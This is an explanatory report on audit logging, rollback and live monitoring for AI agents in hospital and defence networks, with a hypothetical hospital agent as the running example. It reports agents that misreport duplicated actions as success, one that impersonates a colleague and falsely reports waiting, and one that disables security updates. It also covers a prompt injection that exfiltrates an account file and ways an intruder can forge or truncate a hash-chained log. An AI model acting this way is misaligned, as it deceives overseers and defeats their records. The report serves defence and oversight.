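# Observability and rollback requirements for AI agents in safety-critical and defence settings

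## What an agent does and what can be undone

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools, without a person directing each step. Observability is the ability to work out from recorded data what the agent did, on whose authority and on what information. Rollback is the return of a system to an earlier state after something has gone wrong. Both predate agents; databases have kept journals of their changes for decades, partly so that a half-finished operation can be reversed. They matter more with agents than with chatbots, whose wrong answers do harm only if someone relies on them. An agent can act on a wrong conclusion before anyone has checked it, for example by deleting a record or closing a network port.

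A setting is safety-critical if a failure there can injure or kill people, as in a hospital or on a power grid. Defence settings also have adversaries who want such failures to happen.

### The agent loop

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in response to text. The model cannot act directly. Surrounding software gives it a context, which contains the task, standing instructions, a list of available tools and a running record of what has happened so far. The model responds with a tool call, a single request to outside software, such as a database query or a command to a device. The surrounding software runs the call and adds the result to the context, which the model uses to choose its next call. This cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is finished, reaches a limit or is interrupted.

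A hypothetical agent maintains the network of a military hospital. It reads fault reports, patches servers, changes firewall rules (the settings that control which traffic can pass between parts of the network), updates equipment records and orders spare parts, at a rate of 20 actions a minute. A nurse reports that the infusion pumps on one ward have lost contact with the pharmacy system. The agent responds with six tool calls in 18 seconds: it reads the report, looks up the pumps in the device list, reads the firewall's settings, changes the rule that was blocking the pumps, tests the connection and closes the report.

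An agent can also hand part of a job to a sub-agent, which is another loop with its own context and a narrower task, and may get back only a final report. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the cyber agencies of the other Five Eyes countries, says that operators do not always see these chains of delegation. Operators therefore need a trace, a linked record of every step in a task, including the steps sub-agents take.

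The loop also depends on the agent being able to learn from each result what happened, which isn't always possible. If an order for a part times out, the agent cannot tell whether the order or only the confirmation was lost. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran nine recent models through 25,930 episodes on simulated services with faults of this kind. The strongest models, when instructed to act exactly once, repeated the action in 0.5% of episodes where a quick check could show that it had gone through, but in 56% where the original request was still in transit and the check came back empty. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicated action, the agent reported the task as completed, so the hospital could have two ventilator valves on the way when the agent's report mentions only one.

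### Why a script is easier to reverse

Hospitals already automate patching with scripts. A script given the same inputs runs the same steps in the same order, so its author can quickly write an undo script and test the two together. An agent has no fixed list of steps for an undo script to reverse. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that identical prompts can lead to different actions, because the model's output is partly random and because the context or environment may have changed.

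*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes consistency of outcome (whether the agent succeeds every time or only sometimes) from consistency of trajectory (whether it takes similar actions in a similar order). Trajectory matters at least as much as outcome for reversal. Two runs might both fix the infusion pumps and close the nurse's report, but if one opened a single port and the other switched off the whole rule and restarted the gateway, they would need quite different repairs.

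Long chains make this worse because an early mistake affects everything after it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. These figures describe one programming tool and are already dated. The hospital agent would take 900 actions in 45 minutes. If it mistakes one ward's gateway for another's in the first minute, most of those actions may depend on that mistake.

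An agent can also act too fast for a person to review everything it does. If it takes twenty actions a minute and a technician needs a minute to read and judge each one, she falls nineteen actions further behind every minute. She can check a sample of the work or have software monitor it.

The stakes in each setting rise with the size of the possible harm and with how quickly it happens relative to repair. An accounts department may lose only a few days while a corrupted ledger is restored, but a patient may die in the ten minutes it takes to restore a hospital ward's monitors. The same wrong firewall rule can cause either kind of damage, so an agent's technical sophistication is a poor guide to where it is dangerous.

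### Three meanings of rollback

Suppose the hospital agent misreads a report and loosens the firewall rule on forty devices. An engineer then says she has "rolled the agent back", which could mean three things. She may have restored the agent's working state, the context and scratch files from before the misreading, so that it carries on as though it had never seen the report. She may have reversed its effects on the outside world by returning the forty rules to their old settings. Or she may have replaced the agent with a known-good version, an earlier combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions that the hospital had tested and found to work acceptably.

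Restoring an agent's earlier version, its working state or the systems it changed does not restore the other two. If an agent has opened forty firewalls, reinstalling last month's version does not close them. Restoring only the firewalls leaves in place an agent that may open them again. Restoring only the working state is the worst case, because the firewall rules are still loose and the agent no longer has any record of loosening them.

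*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) explains why undoing changes to an agent's working state differs from undoing its effects on the world. It describes the agent's situation at time *t* as a pair, (*E*ₜ, *W*ₜ). *E* is the epistemic state, which is the context and whatever information the agent has accumulated. *W* is the world state, which is the changes the agent's actions have made outside it. The operator holds *E* as a list of entries, and software can cut the list off at any point. *W* is spread over other people's systems, stockrooms and inboxes, and how much of it can be reversed depends on what each action did. A more capable model doesn't remove this limit, because better planning cannot unsend a delivered message.

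Cutting the list also creates a hazard. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, describes how a restored agent can repeat its requests in slightly different words, so that outside services treat them as new and an irreversible action happens twice. For example, an agent that has lost its record of ordering a valve might order another.

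*AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and its environment to the same moment, and keeps a memory of the abandoned attempts so that the agent can learn from them. According to Li, however, the tool treats calls to outside services as irreversible and replays their results from its log, so restoring the environment does not undo those calls. For tasks involving files, the method in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) restores a workspace by deleting the files that the abandoned steps created and returning altered ones to their earlier contents. The paper acknowledges that restoring a checkpoint cannot retract an email. The workspace may include most of what matters for a programming agent, but it includes almost nothing of what matters for the hospital agent.

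Little research addresses rollback. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works and found that only 27 offered any rollback mechanism. That count combines mechanisms for reversing stored information, half-finished workflows and outside effects, and the researchers judge the last kind to be even rarer. The count covers papers, so it does not show what vendors have built.

### Four classes of action

What can come back from the world depends on the action. Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes by their effect on *W*:

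- An action with no change leaves the world as it was. Reading a file or querying a database belongs here.
- An exactly undoable action has an inverse. If exec(*a*) is the effect of carrying out action *a*, there is some action *a*⁻¹ such that exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) = id, where id means "nothing changed". Creating an empty file and then deleting it is the standard case.
- A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a compensating action, a new step that offsets the old one, can leave the world in an acceptable condition. Cancelling a booked ticket for a fee is an example.
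- An irreversible action has no compensation, or none at a bearable cost. Deleting the only copy of a set of data is one.

They call the no-change class "idempotent", which is an unfortunate choice. In computing, the word normally describes an action that has the same effect whether it is done once or twice, and that includes actions that change something, such as switching off a ventilator.

The idea has a long history in databases. Jim Gray, who worked out much of the theory of database transactions, told the magazine Dr. Dobb's that it is really hard to undo a drilled hole or a fired missile, and that his theory treats such things as "real" actions, which one can only compensate for. The newer scheme splits Gray's single class into compensable and irreversible actions. The line between them depends on words like "acceptable" and "prohibitive", which somebody has to define. Li counts a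 double charge as a duplicate even after a refund, because the customer was still charged. A hospital's pharmacy would not accept a double dose, though its finance office might well accept a refunded double charge.

Zhai and colleagues use the four classes to derive their Irreversibility Cost Principle, which concerns actions that turn out to conflict with what the user wants. Reversing such an action costs nothing in the no-change class and usually little in the exactly undoable class. In the compensable class, reversal has a cost that no algorithm can avoid, and in the irreversible class, full repair is impossible. The proof is a few lines long because the result follows from the definitions. The principle is useful for deciding where to direct effort, because a better model cannot lower these costs once the agent has acted, but a supplier can lower them by adding a cancellation function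 to its ordering system.

Their experiments modestly support the principle. Agents worked through simulated tasks, such as planning an event, using tools that were not connected to real systems. The user changed a requirement partway through, and a separate model scored the results from 1 to 5. When every tool was harmless or exactly undoable, the proposed recovery method scored within 0.19 points of an agent that had known about the change from the start. When some tools had effects that could not be exactly undone, the gap was between 0.44 and 0.77 points, though it did not widen steadily as the effects became harder to undo.

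### The class depends on the moment

An action's class can change over time, as email shows. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Anthropic uses an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action, and Li also classes sending mail as irreversible. Each view can be right at a different stage. Many mail services hold an outgoing message for a few seconds, during which the sender can take it back completely. After that, a correction may be enough if the recipient hasn't acted yet. If a surgeon has already cancelled an operation because of the message, a correction repairs very little.

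So a class belongs to an action in its circumstances, and a label fixed to a tool is only a first guess. For the hospital agent the first guesses look like this:

| Task | Usual class | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Read a fault report | No change | Nothing on the network, though text planted in a report can mislead the agent |
| Change a firewall rule | Exactly undoable | Data that leaked, or alarms that went missing, while the wrong rule was in force |
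| Update an equipment record | Exactly undoable, if the system keeps the old entry | A technician returns a faulty pump to the ward because the record says it passed inspection |
| Patch a server | Exactly undoable with a snapshot, a stored copy of the server's earlier state | Without a snapshot, or with new patient data written since, compensable at best |
| Order a part | Compensable | Free to cancel for an hour, perhaps, then a return fee, then no return at all for a part made to order |
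| Reboot the server that carries patient monitoring | Irreversible | The same command on an idle print server does no lasting harm |

Zhai and colleagues propose the reversibility ratio, the share of an agent's tools that fall in the no-change and exactly undoable classes. Counting the rows above as tools, the hospital agent scores 4/6, or about 0.67, and drops to 0.5 if nobody takes snapshots. The ratio is useful for comparing two designs of the same agent, but it is a poor measure of danger because it counts an unwanted box of valves the same as a dark monitor. Zhai and colleagues also infer that a run of *n* actions will contain at least (1 − ratio) × *n* actions outside those two classes, which holds only if the agent uses all its tools about equally often. For the hospital agent, this formula would give a minimum of nearly seven such actions a minute.

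Real agents mostly read and edit. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by Anthropic's customers, 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent taking 20 actions a minute would take an irreversible one roughly every six minutes. The percentage does not transfer cleanly to a hospital, because nearly half the calls came from software engineering, the company used its own model to classify them, and the classification could not separate real use from tests.

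The reboot can cause harm that no restoration undoes, although it looks like the most harmless entry in the table. The server was down for four minutes while the patch took effect, and it came back with every file intact, so a check of the machine alone would find nothing wrong. But this server carries readings from the bedside to the nurses' station, and during those four minutes nobody there could see a heart rhythm change. If a patient's rhythm did change, restoring the server could not give staff back the time they lost to respond. Sending a nurse to each bed beforehand would have made the same command safe, so the command's class depended on a precaution the agent may have had no tool to arrange.

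Banning reboots does not solve the problem either. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise uptime that disables security updates to avoid restarting. On a military network, this would prevent a four-minute interruption but leave the network vulnerable to attack.

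## Recording what the agent did

To restore a firewall rule that an agent changed by mistake, an investigator has to find out which rule it was, its previous contents, and what else the agent did because of the same mistake. The agent's closing report is a poor guide, since Li's agents reported success in most of the episodes in which they had repeated an action. The investigator needs an audit log, a record kept for later review and protected against alteration by anyone whose actions it records, including the agent.

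Chan and colleagues proposed such logs in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), along with real-time monitoring and identifiers that show which agent is taking part in an interaction. They also discussed how these measures would affect privacy and the concentration of power. Software companies have since built much of the recording and some of the identification, mainly to help programmers find faults, and the resulting records lack several fields that investigators need but programmers seldom do.

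### One entry, field by field

The firewall change that reconnected the infusion pumps was the fourth of the hospital agent's six tool calls. A complete entry for it might look like this, with the long hashes cut short:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sequence number | 1204 |
| Time | Requested 14:02:15.210, answered 14:02:15.870 |
| Trace | Task 7f3a, step 4 |
| Agent | netmaint-02, version 3.4 |
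| Delegated by | Duty network officer, under standing order N-7; prompted by fault report 8841 from a nurse on Ward 4 |
| Model and instructions | Exact model version requested; exact model version that answered; instructions, version 31 |
| Information read | Fault report 8841; device list, version 560; firewall settings, version 3381 (full text held separately, with a hash of each) |
| Tool call | change_rule on the Ward 4 firewall, rule 212: from "block pumps to pharmacy, port 8443" to "allow pumps to pharmacy, port 8443" |
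| Result | Accepted; settings now at version 3382 |
| Permission | Role "ward firewall editor", checked at 14:02:15, expires 18:00 |
| Approval | Not required: policy 12 exempts single-rule changes within one ward |
| Previous hash | 9c41…e07a |
| Hash of this entry | 51be…2d90 |

The entry has two times because a request and its answer are separate events. If the answer never comes, the log should record the result as unknown, not as a failure. Clocks on different machines drift apart, so the sequence number determines the order of entries.

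Logging an agent's name is of little use if anyone can act under that name. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and keys, and refusing access to any agent missing from a trusted registry. If two agents share a password, nobody can tell from the log which of them acted. TinyFish, a software vendor, cites a scan of roughly 2,000 servers that offer tools to agents, which found that none had authentication. A server without authentication cannot verify the agent identifiers it logs.

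The delegation field separates the person who prompted the action from the person whose authority the agent used. The nurse reported a fault, but she has no say over firewalls, and the agent acted under the duty officer's standing order. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that existing authorisation software loses this information because it reduces a chain of delegation to one member, usually the most recent caller. Tallam's alternative keeps the whole chain and calculates the agent's authority as the overlap of everyone's permissions:

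A = C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

Each C is the set of unexpired permissions held at one link in the chain. If the officer may edit every firewall in the hospital, the agent may edit only those on the wards, and a sub-agent may edit only the one on Ward 4, then the sub-agent's authority covers only the Ward 4 firewall. An investigator with a record of the chain can recalculate the authority for any past action.

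The model field needs two values, the model requested and the model that responded, because a supplier may answer a request for one model with another. The version number of the agent's instructions is just as important, since changing a single sentence can change what the agent does on every ward.

To find out why the agent changed the wrong rule, an investigator needs to see what the agent read. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the step where each error entered. Their categories include asserting a fact the agent never observed, misreading or dropping part of its input, and choosing badly despite having adequate information. Suppose the hospital agent had opened rule 221 instead of rule 212. It might have invented the number, misread the settings, or read them correctly and picked the wrong rule.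 A log of tool calls alone would look the same in all three cases. The device list itself might also have been wrong, in which case the list would need fixing, not the agent.

The tool call includes the rule's old wording because an engineer needs it to undo the change. If the entry said only "changed rule 212", the engineer would have to guess what to restore.

Permission and approval need separate fields, and neither should be blank. A blank approval field could mean that nobody had to approve the call, that somebody should have and didn't, or that the logger failed. The entry should also record when the system checked permission, because some systems check once at startup and rely on the result for hours. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an attacker can exploit this flaw. If a person approved the call, the entry should tie the approval to the exact arguments, so that nobody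 can later mistake approval to open port 8443 for approval to open every port.

### Joining entries into a trace

A single entry records one step. To see what led to it, an investigator needs the trace, which links the records of all the steps in a task. The most widely shared vocabulary for traces comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for the operating records of software. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start, an end and the identifier of the operation that started it. Every span in a task carries the same trace identifier, so software can rebuild the tree of operations even when spans arrive out of order and from different machines.

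OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* describes the usual shape for an agent: an "invoke_agent" span at the top, with a "chat" span below it for each call to the model and an "execute_tool" span for each tool call. If the hospital agent handed the firewall work to a sub-agent, part of its trace would look like this:

- invoke_agent: netmaint-02
  - chat
  - execute_tool: read_fault_report
  - chat
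  - invoke_agent: firewall-worker
    - chat
    - execute_tool: read_firewall_settings
    - chat
    - execute_tool: change_rule
  - chat
  - execute_tool: test_connection

Honeycomb, which sells software for viewing traces, advises that the calling agent record the handoff and that every sub-agent have its own name. When the calling agent records the handoff, the trace shows that a sub-agent was given work even if the sub-agent crashes before writing anything.

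The trace must also continue from the agent's machine to the tool's. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common format for requests between agents and tool servers. Its maintainers have adopted a convention for including the trace identifier and the calling step's identifier in each request, in a field named "_meta". The tool server copies these identifiers into its own spans so that the spans appear in the right place on the tree. The vendor OpenObserve points out that without these identifiers, an operator usually sees which tool the agent picked but little of what the server did next.

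That link can fail silently. In Strands Agents, an open-source framework for building agents, an error in attaching the trace identifiers does not stop the tool call, because the designers hold that record-keeping must never make a tool call fail. This is sensible for a shopping assistant, but on a hospital network it would allow a firewall change that no trace accounts for. Tallam takes the opposite position, that an action should not proceed unless every control confirms its part. But a rule that strict could leave the pumps disconnected because a disk on the log server is full. A workable compromise when logging fails is to let the agent keep reading, block its changes, and give the duty officer a manual way to make urgent repairs.

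The software surrounding the agents can also produce outputs, so a trace needs to list it as a separate actor. Wang and colleagues searched 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system. In 26 of them, the model supplier's content filter had shut down the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. This count comes from a text search, so it does not depend on the language model the researchers used to annotate the runs. Human reviewers had blamed most of these 26 failures on some other agent.

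The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI are still changing. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, where they had the status "Development" and no official release as of August 21 (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in each of the five preceding versions, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's supplier. Older software may keep using the old names by default, so two agents in the same hospital can record the same fact under different names. An investigator searching for one name will miss entries under the other unless each entry also includes the version of the conventions it follows.

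The defaults are a bigger problem for accountability than the names. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, as they stood before the move, required only one field in every tool-call span, the type of operation. They recommended including the tool's name, but software recorded the arguments and the result only if the operator switched this on. A hospital that kept the defaults could learn that its agent had called change_rule at 14:02, but not which rule it had changed. The project chose this default because arguments and results often contain sensitive data.

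Other information has no standard field. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the model requested and the model that answered, but has no field for the person who delegated the task, the permission relied on or any approval. TinyFish makes the same criticism and attributes the omissions to the intended reader, a developer looking for bugs. An operator can add custom fields for all three, but another organisation's software won't be able to interpret them.

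Of the measures Chan and colleagues proposed, activity logging has come furthest. Three widely used programming agents, VS Code Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code, can export records in OpenTelemetry's format, although Claude Code's traces were still in beta when OpenTelemetry described them. There are fields for agent identifiers, but verifying an agent's identity depends on each operator.

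An agent's audit log has to keep every action that changes something. Ordinary software monitoring often keeps only a sample of traces to save space, which is enough to find out why a service is slow, but a sample may leave out the action that did the damage.

### Three places to record

The most common recorder is part of the agent framework, the software that runs the loop. It can record the context most completely because the framework assembles the context and receives the model's response. But it records only what passes through the framework's own code. If the agent runs a shell command, a text instruction to the operating system, the framework logs the command but not the programs it starts. The recorder also runs on the same machine as the agent, often with the same permissions, so an agent that can edit files there may be able to edit its own log.

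A tool gateway is a separate server meant to handle every tool call. It can record the caller, the arguments, the permission check and the result without relying on the agent to report them accurately. It can't record the agent's context unless the framework sends it, or any call that bypasses the gateway. The hospital can prevent most bypasses by storing the firewall passwords only on the gateway and setting the firewalls to refuse connections from anywhere else.

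The third place to record an agent's actions is the operating system. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this with eBPF, a facility for running small, safety-checked programs inside the core of an operating system. One probe reads the messages between the agent and its model after an encryption library has decrypted them. Another records system events, such as a program starting, a file opening or a network connection. To match the two streams, *AgentSight* tracks which program started which, looks for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model response, and checks whether file names or commands in the response reappear in the events.

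In one test, the researchers asked an agent to build a program from downloaded code. The code's instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt, which got the agent to read a system file listing user accounts and send it to an outside server. AgentSight caught the whole sequence, from the page visit to the outgoing connection, and condensed 521 events into 37. A log kept by the framework might have shown only that a script ran successfully.

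Tasks took slightly longer in the tests with the recorder on. Examining a code collection took 132.33 seconds instead of 127.98 (3.4% longer), writing code took 23.64 instead of 22.54 (4.9%), and compiling took 92.72 instead of 92.40 (0.4%). The paper's claim of under 3% overhead is based on the average of 2.9%. Zheng and colleagues ran each task only three times in each condition and did not report how much the times varied. An agent's running time varies between attempts anyway, so a difference of 1.1 seconds could be chance. The result makes low overhead plausible for a programming agent on one server, but does not establish what the overhead would be in a hospital.

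System-level recording also suits the hospital agent less well than a programmer's agent, because most of the hospital agent's work takes place on other machines. A recorder on the agent's own machine can show that it connected to the Ward 4 firewall, but not which rule changed, unless the recorder also decodes the traffic. A probe attached to one encryption library misses traffic from a program that includes its own library, and a hospital cannot install probes on a supplier's servers.

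| Place | Records best | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | Context, model responses, choice of tool | What a shell command goes on to do; anything the agent can delete |
| Tool gateway | Caller, arguments, permission, result | Calls that bypass it; the context behind a call |
| Operating system | Programs started, files opened, connections made | Permission and approval; changes inside remote devices |

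For an agent that mainly changes other systems, the gateway is the best place to keep the audit log. The framework can supply the context, and the operating system can expose attempts to bypass the gateway. None of the three can record changes inside the firewall, but the firewall keeps its own list of setting changes. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs. Here, every change on the firewall's list should match exactly one entry in either the audit log or the engineers' work records. Software can raise an alarm over any change that matches neither, and that change needs explaining.

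### Hash chains and who may write to the log

The directorate gives the example of an agent that installs security patches and has broad permission to write files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, so the insider erases the evidence without breaking into any system.

A hash chain makes tampering of this sort visible. A hash function H turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, and the same text always gives the same string. Changing one character gives a completely different string, and for a sound function such as SHA-256 nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. The logger begins with an agreed starting value h(0) and calculates a hash for each entry e(i):

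h(i) = H(h(i−1) || e(i))

The sign || means the logger joins the two pieces end to end. Each hash therefore depends on its own entry and, through the previous hash, on every entry before it. To check the log, an auditor starts from h(0), recalculates each hash in turn and compares it with the stored one.

Suppose the log has 1,260 entries and an intruder changes the port in entry 1204 from 8443 to 443. The auditor's value for h(1204) no longer matches the stored one. The intruder could replace the stored hash, but h(1205) depends on the original h(1204), so the mismatch would then appear at h(1205). To remove it, the intruder has to recalculate all 57 hashes from 1204 to 1260. A computer can do that in well under a second because the function is public and needs no secret key, and the forged chain then passes the auditor's test.

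The intruder cannot make the new h(1260) equal the old one. If the hospital sent the original h(1260) to a machine the intruder cannot reach, comparing the two values exposes the forgery.

Deleting entries from the end of the log is even easier. An intruder who removes the last entries, 1204 to 1260, has no hashes to recalculate, because no hash depends on later entries. The remaining 1,203 still form a valid chain. Only an outside copy of the newest hash and its entry number shows that the log used to be longer, so an intruder can remove anything logged since the last copy without being noticed. If the agent takes 20 actions a minute and the logger sends one copy a minute, that is up to about 20 entries. Sending a copy after every entry makes these deletions detectable, but each action must then wait for a second machine, which a field hospital with a broken link may not be able to reach.

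A hash chain also cannot detect entries that were false when they were written. An agent that can write to its log could add an entry falsely claiming that the duty officer approved a change, and the chain would still verify. This risk is a stronger reason than deletion for keeping the agent away from the log. A separate program at the gateway should write the entries from the calls it handles, and label any explanation from the agent as the agent's own statement. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends running agents where they have no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete log records until a person has reviewed it.

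Tallam built a small version of a tamper-evident record along with the authorisation system described above, and reports that it behaved as designed in every trial. The trials tested only the core software, and Tallam leaves testing the full system against live agents to later work.

### Volume and sensitive content

A complete log grows quickly, mostly through repetition. At each step the surrounding software sends the model the whole context again, so a logger that stores every request in full saves hundreds of copies of the first fault report. If each step adds 2 kilobytes and nothing trims the context, *n* steps take up *n*(*n* + 1) kilobytes, or about 811 megabytes for the 900 actions of a 45-minute task. Storing only what each step added takes 1.8 megabytes and loses no information, since software can rebuild any earlier context from these additions.

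Deleting records of the early part of long tasks would be a worse way to save space. Wang and colleagues found that the error typically entered about 18% of the way through a failed run, and that the visible symptom appeared after a median gap of 67% of the run's length. A language model made these judgements, so the exact positions are uncertain. Still, an operator who kept only the last few minutes before a failure would often have a record of the symptom but not of its cause.

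Logs also contain sensitive information. A fault report may name a patient, a tool call may contain a password, and the firewall entries taken together reveal the layout of a military network. The logger should remove passwords and keys before it writes anything, because no investigator needs their values. Patient details are harder to handle, since the investigator may need to know exactly what the agent read. For live systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing such content separately, under its own access controls, and keeping only a reference in the trace. It had not yet agreed on a common format for those references.

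Separate storage also solves a conflict between privacy and the hash chain. If the chain contained the text of the fault report, deleting a patient's name would break every later hash. If it contains only a hash of the report, the hospital can delete the report when the legal retention period ends without breaking the chain. A patient number has so few possible values that somebody could hash them all and look for a match, so the logger should add a long random string before hashing and delete that string together with the content.

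### Written reasoning and replay

Many models write out some reasoning before a tool call, but they produce both in the same way, as text, and nothing guarantees that the reasoning includes what led to the call. An agent's account of its situation can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Anyone who read only those messages would have blamed a slow colleague, but the record of actions showed that the agent had renamed its account.

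Written reasoning is still worth keeping as a lead for investigators. If the hospital agent wrote that rule 212 belonged to Ward 4, an investigator can compare that statement with the settings the agent had read a few seconds earlier. A mismatch is informative whether or not the written reasoning caused the change.

One way to test a suspected cause is to run the task again with one thing changed, but this works less well for agents than for ordinary programs. Replaying the recorded steps always works, but it only shows the same events again. Running the model again on the recorded context may produce a different choice. Some suppliers accept a seed, a number that sets the starting point for the model's random sampling, but OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely" to return the same result. The supplier may also have withdrawn that version of the model since.

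A small chance of a different choice at each step adds up over a long task. Suppose the model has a 99% chance of repeating its original choice at each step, provided all earlier steps matched. The chance of reproducing 100 steps is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the chance of reproducing 900 steps is about 1 in 8,500.

An engineer can still measure how likely the agent is to repeat a mistake by running it many times. She can build a copy of the ward network, so that no call reaches a real firewall, and start the agent 50 times from the context recorded just before the mistake. If it opens the wrong rule in 30 runs, the fault will probably recur on other wards until someone changes the instructions or the device list. If it does so only once, she learns that the mistake is rare, but not what triggered it that afternoon.

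## Detecting a fault while the agent is running

Engineers can replay a recorded mistake to explain it, but only after the harm has happened. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* introduces AgentRx, which searches a finished run for its first critical failure and is 23.6 percentage points more accurate at locating it than ordinary prompting of a language model. A hospital ward whose infusion pumps have just gone offline needs help before a finished run can be analysed.

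A monitor is a rule, program, model or person that checks an agent's behaviour while it runs and can raise an alarm. Its value depends on what it detects, how quickly, and how often it is wrong.

### Exposure

Exposure is the number of actions an agent takes between its first wrong action and the moment it stops:

N = r × (t_detect + t_decide + t_stop)

Here r is the agent's rate of action, t_detect is the time from the first wrong action to the alarm, t_decide is the time someone needs to judge the alarm and choose a response, and t_stop is the time the stop takes to work.

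Suppose the hospital agent mistakes Ward 6's gateway for Ward 4's and begins changing the wrong firewall rules. Nobody notices for 40 minutes, until a nurse on Ward 6 calls to report that her pumps have lost their connection to the pharmacy system. The duty officer takes 4 minutes to trace the problem to the agent and another minute to cut off its access. At 20 actions a minute, the agent takes N = 20 × (40 + 4 + 1) = 900 actions before it loses access. If the share of irreversible actions matched the 0.8% in Anthropic's sample of tool calls, about seven of the 900 would be irreversible.

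Faster detection helps most here. An alarm after 2 minutes would reduce exposure from 900 actions to 140, while an instant stop alone would remove only 20. The officer's decision would account for 80 of those 140 actions. The hospital could remove that delay by letting the alarm pause the agent automatically, which would leave 60 actions, but every false alarm would then interrupt the agent's work.

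The rate r has to include the actions of sub-agents. Five sub-agents working in parallel at 20 actions a minute each would take 4,500 actions in the same 45 minutes.

Exposure counts actions but doesn't measure their severity. If the first wrong action reboots the server that runs patient monitoring, an exposure of 1 is already too high, and only a check before the action could have prevented the reboot.

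### Which agents need live monitoring

Monitoring takes money and attention, so an operator has to decide where to use it. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* offers a framework for that decision. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups, published it in September 2025. Staff of OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub, all of which sell agents, helped write it. The paper defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that flags anomalies in an agent's behaviour as they happen, and either halts the agent or passes the problem to a person.

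The main argument for detecting faults while an agent is running is that the agent's own actions cause the incident, so the time around those actions is when an operator can still intervene. Another argument is that safety-critical industries have shown that failure detection reduces harm. That precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because a pressure sensor in a power station detects a few known faults, whereas an agent with a dozen tools can go wrong in ways nobody has listed.

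The framework uses three factors to judge how much detection an agent needs:

- Stakes are the seriousness of a failure's consequences. They are high if the agent can alter critical systems, handles sensitive data or works where people's health is at risk, and low if it schedules meetings or summarises text.
- Reversibility is how easily someone can correct a failure afterwards. Payments, sent messages and deleted or overwritten data count as irreversible, and work in a test environment counts as reversible.
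- Affordances are what the agent's design enables it to do. An agent that chooses and combines its own tools and keeps memory between sessions can fail in subtler ways than one with a preset workflow.

The hospital agent rates high on all three. The list of irreversible actions is coarser than Zhai and colleagues' four classes, and an operator who applied it literally would treat nearly every network change as irreversible.

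Each factor also affects the kind of detection an operator should choose. High stakes justify the expense of a faster alarm. Irreversible actions need a check before they run, because an alarm afterwards comes too late. An agent with broad affordances needs several different monitors, since no one can predict which failure will occur. Partnership on AI likewise recommends layers of checks before actions, during execution and across steps. It acknowledges that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly calibrated monitor either overwhelms its operators or misses critical failures.

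### What each kind of monitor catches

The simplest monitor is a list of fixed rules. The hospital might forbid any firewall change that admits traffic from the visitors' wireless network, or more than ten changes to one ward's firewall in an hour. A program can check such rules almost instantly, always gives the same result for the same action, and can report which rule an action broke. But somebody has to think of each rule in advance. The agent's first change on Ward 6 would pass, because the agent is allowed to change single firewall rules on any ward.

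*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a rule-based monitor that read agents' traces and withheld answers that looked unreliable. The monitor took a median of 7 microseconds per trace, compared with 3.6 seconds for the agent's own model. In an analysis of recorded runs, 56% of all answers were wrong. The monitor's best layer withheld 139 answers, of which 85% were wrong. Another layer withheld 62 answers, of which only 24% were wrong, so it did worse than choosing answers at random. One cause was a pattern for finding numbers that also matched list numbering and parts of dates.

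The monitor took few resources to run, but it blocked good work and did badly in a direct comparison with an unmonitored control. The control answered 144 tasks correctly and the monitored agent only 41. The control was wrong on 100 of the 186 tasks where the monitor withheld an answer, while random withholding would have been expected to catch 130 errors. The paper concludes that the monitor is a low-resource filter for one type of failure, errors in running tools.

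A behavioural baseline is a record of what the agent normally does. Monitoring software raises an alarm when the agent departs too far from it, without needing a list of forbidden actions. Suppose the hospital agent usually makes 12 firewall changes an hour, with a standard deviation of 4 (a measure of how much the count varies from hour to hour). An alarm set three standard deviations above the average would sound above 24 changes. It would catch a sudden jump to 60 changes in an hour, but not a fault that added 8. It would also sound on the day of an urgent security update, when the hospital might need 60 changes.

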